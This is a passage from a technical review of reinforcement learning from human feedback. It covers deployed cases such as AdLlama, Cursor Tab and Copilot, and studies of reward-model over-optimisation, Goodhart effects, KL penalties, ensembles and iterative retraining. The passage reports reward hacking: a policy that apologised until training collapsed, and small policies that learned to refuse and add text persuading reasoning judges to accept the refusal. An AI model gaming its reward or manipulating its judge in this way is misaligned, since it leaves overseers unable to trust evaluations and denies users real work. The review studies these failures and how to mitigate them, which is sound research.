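Advertising text is a much narrower task. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called AdLlama to suggest variations on an advertiser's text. Their preference data came from Facebook's records of past campaigns rather than from paid raters. They paired texts that an advertiser had run with the same image, title and target audience, and trained a reward model to prefer the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views). They also tried a reward model that predicted click-through rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. They then optimized AdLlama with PPO, using the usual KL penalty and a second penalty on length because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

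From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate curated examples. Both models started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Over the ten weeks, advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.03, which implies a range of roughly 1% to 13% for the true effect) and created 18.5% more ad variations. Advertisers decide which suggestions to run and may edit them first, so the increase in click-through rate depends on their choices as well as the model.

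This was one round of training on old data, most of it about ads that people wrote. The result measures the effect of moving from imitation to reinforcement learning, but not what a second round would have added. Jiang and colleagues also note that clicks are a stand-in for purchases, which advertisers ultimately want but which are too rare to give a usable signal.

### Accepted code

The code editor Cursor runs the fastest cycle of these cases. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025), the company releases a new checkpoint to users, records which suggestions they accept, and has the data for the next training step within one and a half to two hours. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Users' reactions provide the reward directly,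 so Cursor doesn't need a reward model, which could go out of date.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

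The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01). Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. The new model would make 79, of which users would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. Having fewer suggestions to reject helps someone trying to concentrate, but most of the gain could come from learning when not to make a suggestion, with little improvement in the code itself. Jackson and colleagues compare only the old and new models, so their results don't show whether the early updates gained more than the late ones. Cursor followed this in March 2026 with a post on improving Composer, its coding agent, through what it calls real-time RL.

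GitHub found a weakness in this signal with its coding assistant, Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, but the company realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It then added other targets, including how many of the accepted characters stay in the code, and reports a 20% rise in that measure. GitHub has also used reinforcement learning and new data pipelines in several major updates to the Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit. As with Meta's chat model, the targets and data changed as the rounds went on.

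### A plan for sales conversations

Conversations with customers are harder, because the result may arrive many messages after the reply that caused it. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO* (Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train a model that suggests replies for a business's staff to send. The company training the model deploys the current version in an A/B test and records which conversations end in a purchase or another desired outcome. From these records it trains a function Q, which estimates the expected outcome if the business receives a given suggestion at a given point and the current model makes all later suggestions. Ordinary PPO then trains the model using Q as the reward model, and the company repeats the cycle with the improved model.

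They prove that if the new model's suggestions have at least as high an expected Q as the old model's at every point in every conversation, the new model's expected outcome is at least as good overall. In principle, no round would then make the model worse. However, the guarantee depends on an accurate Q, and Q is reliable only for the kinds of suggestion that the current model makes. They give this as a reason for collecting new conversations in each round, since repeated improvement on old ones soon leads the model to make suggestions that the data don't cover. If the first model always makes nearly the same suggestion, even new data will cover little, so they consider prompting it to vary its tone and length at random.

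The paper gives a reason to expect gains from successive rounds, but it contains no experiments. It describes carrying out the method through a series of A/B tests and mentions that trials on live traffic are under way.

### Three rounds with equal data

Among these cases, the best direct comparison between repeated rounds and a single pass over the same material comes from a smaller academic and industrial study, *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025). The study started with 60,000 texts, mostly things people had posted online. A model turned each text into a question that the text would answer. The model being trained then wrote several answers, and a 7-billion-parameter judge model scored them using the original text as a reference. The best and worst answers became a preference pair for DPO.

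In one experiment, the researchers used all the texts in a single pass. In another, they split the texts into three equal parts and, after training on each part, had the updated model write the answers for the next part. The test was AlpacaEval 2, a broad set of 805 questions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own, and the adjusted win rate statistically corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's preference for long answers.

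| Training | Adjusted win rate (%) | Gain (points) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.11 | – | 14.72 | 1,676 |
| Round 1 | 30.85 | 13.74 | 28.62 | 1,821 |
| Round 2 | 34.07 | 3.22 | 35.48 | 2,200 |
| Round 3 | 37.51 | 3.44 | 42.31 | 2,587 |
| Single pass, all data | 35.93 | 18.82 | 33.05 | 1,705 |

The first round produced two-thirds of the total gain. The next two rounds added about equal amounts, so the gains fell sharply after the first round but then held steady for the rest of the experiment. Splitting the data into rounds beat the single pass by 1.58 points, but that advantage may be partly luck. With 805 questions, a win rate near 36% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, though the comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both models answered the same questions.

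The answers also grew by 54% over the three rounds, while the single pass left their length almost unchanged. Without the correction for length, the three rounds appear to beat the single pass by more than nine points. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the growth and call for better control of length. Human raters can also prefer longer answers, so using them would not necessarily have prevented the growth.

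In this experiment, people supplied the original texts but did not judge the answers, and the task was not narrow. In a separate single-round experiment that comes closer to narrow training, Tan and colleagues trained a model on Goodreads book reviews and tested it on prompts about books. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, its win rate was 7% higher than that of a model trained with the same method on general texts.

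### Looking for a ceiling

These cases differ in what the reward records and in who decides whether the model has improved.

| Case | Source of the reward | Measure of success | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Raters' judgements | Raters' judgements | Finished models |
| Meta's social chat | Mainly annotators' judgements | Raters' judgements before launch, users' behaviour after | 14 successive comparisons |
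| Facebook ads | Users' clicks | Users' clicks | One round |
| Cursor Tab | Users' acceptances | Users' acceptances | One comparison after many updates |
| Sales replies | Customers' behaviour | Not yet measured | None |
| Posts as references | A model's scores, guided by human texts | Another model's judgements | Three rounds |

Accepting a suggestion in a code editor is partly a judgement and partly a behaviour, because the programmer has usually read the suggestion first. A click on an ad is weaker evidence about the ad's text, since people also click out of curiosity or by accident. Behavioural data is plentiful and easy to collect, which makes quick rounds possible. But clicks or chat time can keep rising long after careful readers would have stopped seeing any improvement, so such data could fail to show a ceiling on quality.

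The only long series of results comes from Meta's social chat models, and its gains do not level off. A model with 70 billion parameters was still gaining engagement after a dozen rounds, which counts against the idea that a fixed architecture reaches its limit in the first few rounds. It is unknown when the gains would have ended, because the last published version was still 5.0% ahead of its predecessor in engagement depth. If they had ended, the cause would have been hard to identify, because the reward models, prompts, algorithm, product and possibly the base model all changed during the series.

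Comparing each version only with its predecessor can also hide a lack of overall progress, because users' tastes can change back and forth. A chattier version might beat a terse one, then lose to a terser version some months later because users have tired of the chattiness. Every test then shows a gain, even though the model ends up where it began. A company could check for this by keeping an early version and having raters compare it with the newest one on the same prompts. Meta's comparisons with GPT-4o before launch were similar, but they stop at V7.

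A round without gains is just as hard to interpret, because it may not mean that the method has stopped working. At the end of November 2024, after a year of work on the same model size, Meta had a new version with no gain in breadth and a loss in depth. The next version, six weeks later, had the largest depth lift of the series.

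## What happens when a model is trained too long against one reward model?

Reward models scored Meta's V12 and the over-trained summarisers of Stiennon and colleagues highly, but people rated them poorly. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model to find the point where this kind of decline begins, and their study is still the main reference on over-optimisation. The general problem, that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it, is called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

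### Replacing the raters with a model

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained for InstructGPT. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a broad mix of requests, and the answer with the higher gold score always counted as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues kept back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by PPO, and repeated some runs with a 6-billion-parameter policy. They plotted the gold scores throughout but did not use them to optimise the policy.

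The proxies are deliberately smaller than the gold model. In real RLHF, a reward model imitates human judgement, which is far more complicated than the reward model itself. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes having a small proxy learn from a large gold model as a way to simulate that mismatch.

The simulation's gold labels contain no noise, whereas human raters often disagree. The gold model also makes mistakes. One sample request in the paper is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" as the best of ten answers. Its pick from 100 was a muddled description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48), which is ordinary over-optimisation. Its pick from 30,000 was a definition of a pothole,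 yet the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiments therefore measure how far a policy departs from the gold model's standard, and don't include any further gap between that standard and human preferences.

### Two laws for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured a policy's distance from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed

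R = d × (a − b × d)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d × (a − b × log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold scores. The constants a and b come from fitting the curves and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast true reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly the decline offsets that rise.

The researchers found these laws by trying different equations, so the laws describe the data without explaining them. But they chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning law can't be right very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

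The peak of each curve is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, which gives a peak at d = a/(2b) and a height of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

At that point a − b log d equals b, and the height of the peak is simply b × d.

For illustration, take a = 0.35 and b = 0.1 (invented values) in the reinforcement learning law.

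| d | KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.14 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 400 | 1.01 |
| 33.1 | 1,097 | 0 |
| 40 | 1,600 | −0.76 |

The first 16 nats of KL divergence produce more than two-thirds of the improvement possible with this reward model. The curve is flat around its peak, so stopping at half the peak's KL divergence would lose only about 5% of the gain. Past d = 33, the policy is worse than before training, though its proxy score may still be rising.

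Best-of-n is harder to over-optimize. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.12, again invented, the gold reward peaks at about n = 1,400 and falls back to zero only at about 200 billion drafts per request. When Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

With larger proxies, training could go further before the true reward peaked. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of a fitted every proxy size, and b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in b matter a lot because b appears in an exponent. In the example, lowering b from 0.1 to 0.09 moves the peak out to d = 18 and raises its height by a third, to 1.62. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly.

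In these runs, a policy five times larger did not postpone the point at which more training began to do harm. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both, so the reward model seems to have determined when the harm began. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and they say that a fuller study might find a trend.

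### Why selecting on a proxy goes wrong

Any reward model makes errors, and some of them are close to random. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among answers with a proxy score of c, the average quality is then

c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

This is the standard rule for predicting one normal variable from another, which divides their covariance by the variance of the predictor. The covariance of X with X + Z is just Var(X), because the noise is unrelated to quality. If noise and quality vary equally, half of the apparent gain is noise, so an answer that scores 2 is on average only 1 better than a typical answer, and an answer that scores 4 is 2 better. The true gain still grows with the score, so this kind of noise slows improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues prove this exactly for normal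 noise and approximately for noise confined to a very narrow range. Since their gold scores fall, something other than this kind of noise must be causing the decline.

One possibility is that the errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses problems with right and wrong answers and normally distributed scores. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, best-of-n first improves accuracy and then lowers it, because the most extreme scores increasingly belong to wrong answers. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

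n = exp(gap² / (2 × difference in spread²))

where the gap is the difference between the two averages. With a gap of 1 point and a difference in spread of 0.2, this happens at about 270,000 drafts. A difference of 0.3 brings it down to about 260. The formula gives only a rough scale and not the best n, but it shows that a reward model can be right on average and still pick badly from a large pool.

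Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their own runs to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in the training comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, and eventually the extra length stops helping or starts to annoy readers. The team observed optimised policies writing very long answers where people would have wanted short ones. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, whose classification of Goodhart effects the paper uses, call this the extremal variant and call selection on noise the regressional variant.

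In their causal variant, a feature is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. Well-informed writers tend to have more to say, so longer answers tend to be better, but padding an answer doesn't make its author better informed. Selecting on such a feature wastes effort much as selecting on noise does. In their last variant, the adversarial one, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their laws might break down once models could.

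*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned a crude feature, giving high scores to answers that contained apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept apologising until training collapsed.

The decline also occurs on narrow tasks. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used a proxy that rewarded surface features of legal writing, while the true measure was whether the model answered a yes-or-no question of law correctly. Correctness rose and then fell as the proxy score kept improving. Much of the fall came from the model abstaining instead of answering, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the underlying ability.

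Overrating an answer that already scores near the top has a much larger effect than misjudging a poor one, because the multiplier exp(reward/β) grows so steeply. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives this result formally and finds that a proxy with errors only among the best answers can look fine at small KL and then fail badly as KL grows. Because average proxy and gold scores can hide disagreements among the highest-scoring answers, Wolf and colleagues compare the full distributions instead.

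### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether it can still be over-optimised, using the narrow task of summarising Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They tried seven values of β for each, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

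Win rates rose with KL and then fell for all three methods. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse, so over-optimisation began before the model had seen every comparison once. IPO declined least, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the rise and fall remains uncertain.

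Model size made more difference here than in Gao and colleagues' runs. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost at once. The two results may be compatible, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

This happens because the DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two compared answers have changed relative to each other. Suppose the reference model gives three possible answers to a prompt equal probability, and raters have split evenly between the first two and never seen the third. A policy that gives the first two 49% each and the third 2% has the same loss as one that gives the first two 1% each and the third 98%. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, infinitely many such solutions exist. In a small artificial example with a single comparison, all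 three methods moved probability onto sequences outside the data.

They also tested a correction for length, since DPO tends to lengthen answers. It changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't remove the decline. The usual training statistics wouldn't have revealed the problem either. For a given model size, how accurately a policy's implied rewards ranked the human comparisons barely predicted the quality of its summaries. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in RLHF, in DPO and in methods that only select among a model's answers.

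### Does the KL penalty prevent it?

The KL penalty is the standard remedy, and its record is mixed. Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, where its gold score matched that of an unpenalised policy at the same distance, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The team left the penalty out of all their other runs, but they caution that the result may depend heavily on training settings.

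*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports results that seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding. Raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, and so did capping the reward. But a penalty that acted like early stopping would produce the same result if the weakly penalised run had gone past its peak. The finding would be contradicted only if a penalised policy did better than an unpenalised one at the same distance.

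The protection a KL penalty can offer depends on the reward model's most extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much less rare than under a normal distribution. If the reference model's answers score above t with probability 1/t², and the high scores are all errors, then one answer in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains at least 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from that model. If it instead writes answers that score above 100,000 once in 10,000 times, it gains at least as much with a divergence of about 0.001 nats. The divergence can therefore shrink towards zero while the proxy reward stays very high and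 the answers are no better than the reference model's.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, however, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The proof assumes that quality itself has no upper limit. This result extends Gao and colleagues' point about normally distributed noise to a wider class of errors.

Kwa and colleagues then tested which case applies to real reward models. They scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.02 points. Catastrophic failure of this kind therefore looks unlikely with reward models like Starling. However, the reassuring theorem assumes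 that errors are independent of quality, and they probably aren't. For instance, a bias toward long answers affects some kinds of answer more than others. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

The penalty holds the policy back from good changes as well as bad ones. Some developers have dropped it for tasks with verifiable rewards. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for mathematical reasoning, leaves it out on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), also with an automatic check as the reward, raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A check can accept both genuine solutions and tricks, and the penalty pulls the model back to its original mixture of the two, which helps only if further training would have made the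 mixture worse. Neither case supports dropping the penalty with a learned reward model, which is easier to exploit than a check.

### Stopping in time, or making the reward harder to exploit

If the penalty mainly slows training, a team could instead stop when quality peaks, but that point is hard to identify because the proxy score keeps rising past it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop. With a standard reward model and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, GPT-4 judged the results better than those from a KL penalty. For best-of-n, *Whether or Where?* (2026) tests a rule that uses held-out answers with known outcomes to choose the number of drafts. On a narrow task, a few hundred careful human ratings might provide enough labels to show whether quality has started to fall. How far it is safe to go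 also depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on, a relationship that Aouad and colleagues studied with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

Other remedies aim to make the reward harder to exploit. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models so that an answer gets a high reward only if they agree. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two ways to do this, which are to take the lowest score or to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose three reward models give one answer 4.0, 1.0 and 1.0, and another answer 1.8, 1.7 and 1.9. A plain average ranks the first answer higher, 2.0 to 1.8, because one model gave it 4.0. Taking the lowest score ranks the second higher, 1.7 to 1.0. With the lowest score, an error can raise the policy's reward only if every model in the ensemble makes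 it.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tried this in Gao and colleagues' setup, reproduced their curves and found that the cautious ways of combining scores improved performance and greatly reduced over-optimisation. Ensembles are weak against errors their members share. If all the members have learned from the same comparisons that longer is better, even the lowest score for a padded answer will be high. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) notes this lack of diversity and the cost of several full-size reward models. It instead trains small add-ons to one shared model, with a training term that encourages them to differ. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues vary the random seed from pretraining onwards, which is much more expensive, but still found in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking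 without eliminating it.

Ackermann and colleagues, whose resets of the reference model appeared earlier, later penalized regions where small changes in the policy's weights change the reward sharply. They reason that answers of similar quality should get similar scores, so a narrow spike in the reward is probably an error. They subtract a multiple of the squared length of the gradient (the vector of these sensitivities) from the objective. In one test, a small model learned school mathematics from a language model acting as judge. The gradient rose sharply just as true accuracy collapsed, but accuracy didn't collapse when they added the penalty. Across their experiments, the gradient penalty did better than a KL penalty. However, it has no obvious way to correct a broad, smooth error, such as a mild preference for length everywhere, and they say their theory doesn't cover flat regions where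 the reward is wrong.

None of these methods teaches the reward model anything new, unlike retraining it on the policy's latest answers.

### When the gold model is fooled as well

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model design with much newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. They used its grades, on a scale from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning in imitation of the gold judge. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

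Policies trained with the quick judges showed the usual pattern, in which the training reward kept rising while the gold judge's scores began to fall. Adding a KL penalty didn't help. Policies trained with the reasoning judges kept very high scores from the gold judge on both old and new prompts. The two kinds of judge had differed only slightly on a test of agreement with the gold judge, so accuracy on a fixed set of answers did not reliably predict how well a judge would work in training.

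When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to refuse the request and add text that led the judge to accept the refusal as justified, even though the reasoning judges had solved the problem by the experiment's own measure. The same strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On a public test of creative writing with GPT-4.1 as judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won about 90% of comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several far stronger models.

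This is close to the adversarial variant that Gao and colleagues expected only from more capable systems, but here a small policy produced it with enough training. It also means that in any gold-model study, the gold score may rise only because the policy has found an error that the proxy and gold model share. A falling gold score is still good evidence of over-optimisation.

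## Does fresh feedback in each round remove the limit?

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers should correct the errors the policy has been exploiting. If the policy has started to pad its summaries, the next batch of comparisons contains padded summaries, raters mark them down, and the new reward model stops rewarding padding. But the new reward model has its own errors, and the policy then learns to exploit those.

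Two simulation studies test whether fresh feedback reduces over-optimisation or only shifts it, and at first they seem to disagree. Wolf and colleagues found that over-optimisation became milder from one round to the next. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe conditions in which thousands of rounds do not stop it.

### Four simulated rounds

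Wolf and colleagues trained Pythia-410m, an open language model with 410 million parameters, on a broad set of instructions. In each round this model, the policy, wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better answer in each pair. A reward model with 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs) learned from these choices, and the team then used PPO to train the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

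The KL penalty was almost zero. With β at 0.0001, a policy that had moved 200 nats from its starting point lost 0.02 points of reward, so only the reward model's accuracy kept it from drifting.

In the first round, true reward rose and then fell, as in the single-round studies, and it dropped below zero beyond about 200 nats. When the team restarted the policy from the supervised model each round, true reward in the fourth round stayed positive even at those distances. The proxy and gold scores also moved closer together with every round. However, the gains flattened after about three rounds, and every configuration still showed a little over-optimisation after the fourth.

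Wolf and colleagues put the two reward models' scores on a common scale and compared the whole distributions to see where the models still disagreed. In each round, the disagreement grew once the policy's answers no longer resembled those in the reward model's training data, and it grew fastest in the first round. Each new batch of comparisons therefore widens the range of answers that the reward model can score reliably, but further training can still take the policy outside that range.

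A distance of 200 nats is large. Stiennon and colleagues' summariser stopped at 14, although its texts were also much shorter. A team that stops early may never reach the collapse, with or without new comparisons. Further rounds would still help somewhat, because they also improved true reward at a given distance.

### Which comparisons to keep

Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and the advantage was already visible in the second round. Training it on a sample from every batch worked slightly better than training it on the same number of comparisons from the newest batch alone. Allowing the sample to include the same prompt more than once made little difference.

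The two methods that used a constant amount of data still avoided the first round's collapse, so judging newer answers must have helped without more data. Pooling probably did even better because its dataset was four times as large by the fourth round.

The study has no run in which all 4,000 comparisons come from the first model's answers, so we can't tell how much of the pooled result depends on collecting the data in rounds. The equal-data test by Bai and colleagues suggests that those comparisons would have been less useful than ones collected in rounds.

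Pooling increases each reward model's training time in proportion to the number of rounds. With human raters, the extra training adds little to the total cost, because the judgements cost far more. On a narrow task, old comparisons should also stay valid as long as the raters' standard stays the same.

### Merging reward models from different rounds

A team could instead keep the reward models from every round and combine them. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights into a single network. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these clearly beat using the latest model alone, and none matched pooling. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved greatly and came close to pooling by the fourth round.

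One possible reason for the weak results is that reward models from different rounds were trained on different kinds of answers. Suppose the first-round model gives a bad new answer a 5 and three later models give it a 1. The average is 2, so the first-round model's mistake doubles the reward. Taking the lowest score removes that mistake, but it creates another if the first-round model gives a good answer a 0 because it wasn't trained on any like it. Running several reward models on every practice answer also takes more computing time and memory than running a single model with their averaged weights.

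### Where to restart the policy

Restarting from the supervised model each round was the safest choice, and no alternative achieved more true reward at the same distance from that model. Each restart discards the previous policy, so only the comparisons and reward models carry over to the next round. According to Nie and colleagues, Meta restarted its social chat models in much the same way.

Continuing from the last policy saves that work but keeps the policy's faults. In runs with sampled comparisons, the continued policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When the policy was instead restarted each round, with comparisons sampled the same way, results improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the long-trained policy giving nearly the same answer each time, which leaves PPO few different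 answers to learn from.

They also tried a compromise between the two, which sets the new starting weights to

(1 − η) × last round's starting weights + η × last round's final weights

With η at 1, this is the same as continuing, and with η at 0.5 the new start lies halfway between the two. On average, true reward rose from round to round, and the gain was larger with the bigger reward model. Wolf and colleagues suspect that with more rounds this method could match or overtake restarting. But the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover with this method either.

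A team that wants to build on the last policy therefore has to stop each round before true reward falls, so it needs a check on quality other than the proxy score.

### The feedback loop between policy and reward model

Gauthier and colleagues start from the fact that in repeated training the policy's answers become the reward model's training data. They treat the process as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. Here the policy is the leader, and the reward model responds by fitting the judgements on whatever the policy wrote. Ordinary RLHF ignores that response and optimises the policy as if the reward model were fixed. Taking it into account gives a different target:

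effective reward = proxy reward + steering term

The proxy reward is the score the reward model currently gives an answer. The steering term measures how training the reward model on that answer would change the average score of the policy's answers. To calculate it, one first works out how the reward model's weights would shift if the answer counted slightly more in the training data, which statisticians call the answer's influence. The term is positive if this shift would raise the policy's average score and negative if it would lower it.

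A simplified version considers only the effect of an answer on its own score, with a reward model that learns from numerical ratings. The steering term is then roughly

−(proxy reward − true reward) × sensitivity

where sensitivity is how strongly a training step on the answer changes its score. Suppose answer A has a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 1, answer B has 2.5 for both, and the sensitivity is 0.5. Ordinary training favours A. The effective reward of A is 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2, while B keeps its 2.5, so the corrected target favours B. An underrated answer would get a bonus.

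Gauthier and colleagues argue that without the steering term, the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and that retraining on those answers reinforces the errors. They call this alignment collapse. In their appendix, they give a milder account, in which retraining may well correct the overrated answers, but by then the policy has moved on to others that the new reward model overrates. The milder account is more plausible if the raters judge accurately, because when a bad answer loses a comparison, the reward model is not trained to rate it highly. Even then, if every new comparison is about overrated answers, a small reward model may fit those and become less accurate about the rest.

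The remedy also has a drawback. The exact steering term increases with any change in the reward model that raises the policy's scores, whether or not the scores become more accurate. Optimising it could therefore favour answers that make the reward model's scores too high. Gauthier and colleagues accept that a higher value of their objective need not mean higher quality, but they expect the objective to help because it should keep the policy among answers that the reward model has plenty of data on.

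### A correction tested on Llama

Their method, foresighted policy optimisation, adds the steering term to the reward during training. The exact term requires too much computation for a large network, so they use the simplified one. The simplified term still needs the true reward, which is available only in a simulation.

They propose two practical substitutes. One drops the unknown error and penalises only sensitivity. It resembles the gradient penalty of Ackermann and colleagues but measures sensitivity to the reward model's weights. The other, called lookahead, estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If the update reduced the margin by which the reward model favours an answer, the reward model was probably overrating that answer. In one training run, this estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time.

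The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters. In each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight answers to one prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. The reward model then learned from a comparison of that answer with one from a frozen copy of the same Llama model, which also served as the rater. Gauthier and colleagues compared the trained models on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The table shows two sets of results, each from a different judge and each compared with ordinary repeated RLHF.

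| Correction | Judge | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses true reward | Llama-3.3-70B | 188 | 144 | 485 | 56.6% |
| Sensitivity only | Llama-3.3-70B | 140 | 135 | 542 | 50.9% |
| Uses true reward | Qwen3.5-9B | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead | Qwen3.5-9B | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The correction that uses the true reward helped with both judges, but nobody could apply it outside a simulation. Penalising sensitivity alone made no clear difference. Lookahead led by 41 questions, and a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. In the runs with lookahead, all three models scored about 49% on MMLU, so general knowledge was unaffected.

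The simulated rater makes these results hard to interpret. It scored each answer by how predictable the text was under the frozen Llama model, which has little to do with whether the answer is true. Because the policy started as the same model, the rater in effect gave higher scores to text the policy was likely to write before training. A correction based on that score may therefore work partly like a KL penalty, by keeping the policy close to where it started.

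Some wins may also reflect caution. The judge's instructions were to punish confident false statements, and in five of ten sample answers in the paper, the model trained with the true reward said it could not provide or find the information. One of those questions asked it to complete the name of a Gulf state, "the United what?". All the comparisons are between trained models, so they don't show that ordinary repeated training made the original Llama model worse.

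### Why one study finds recovery and the other collapse

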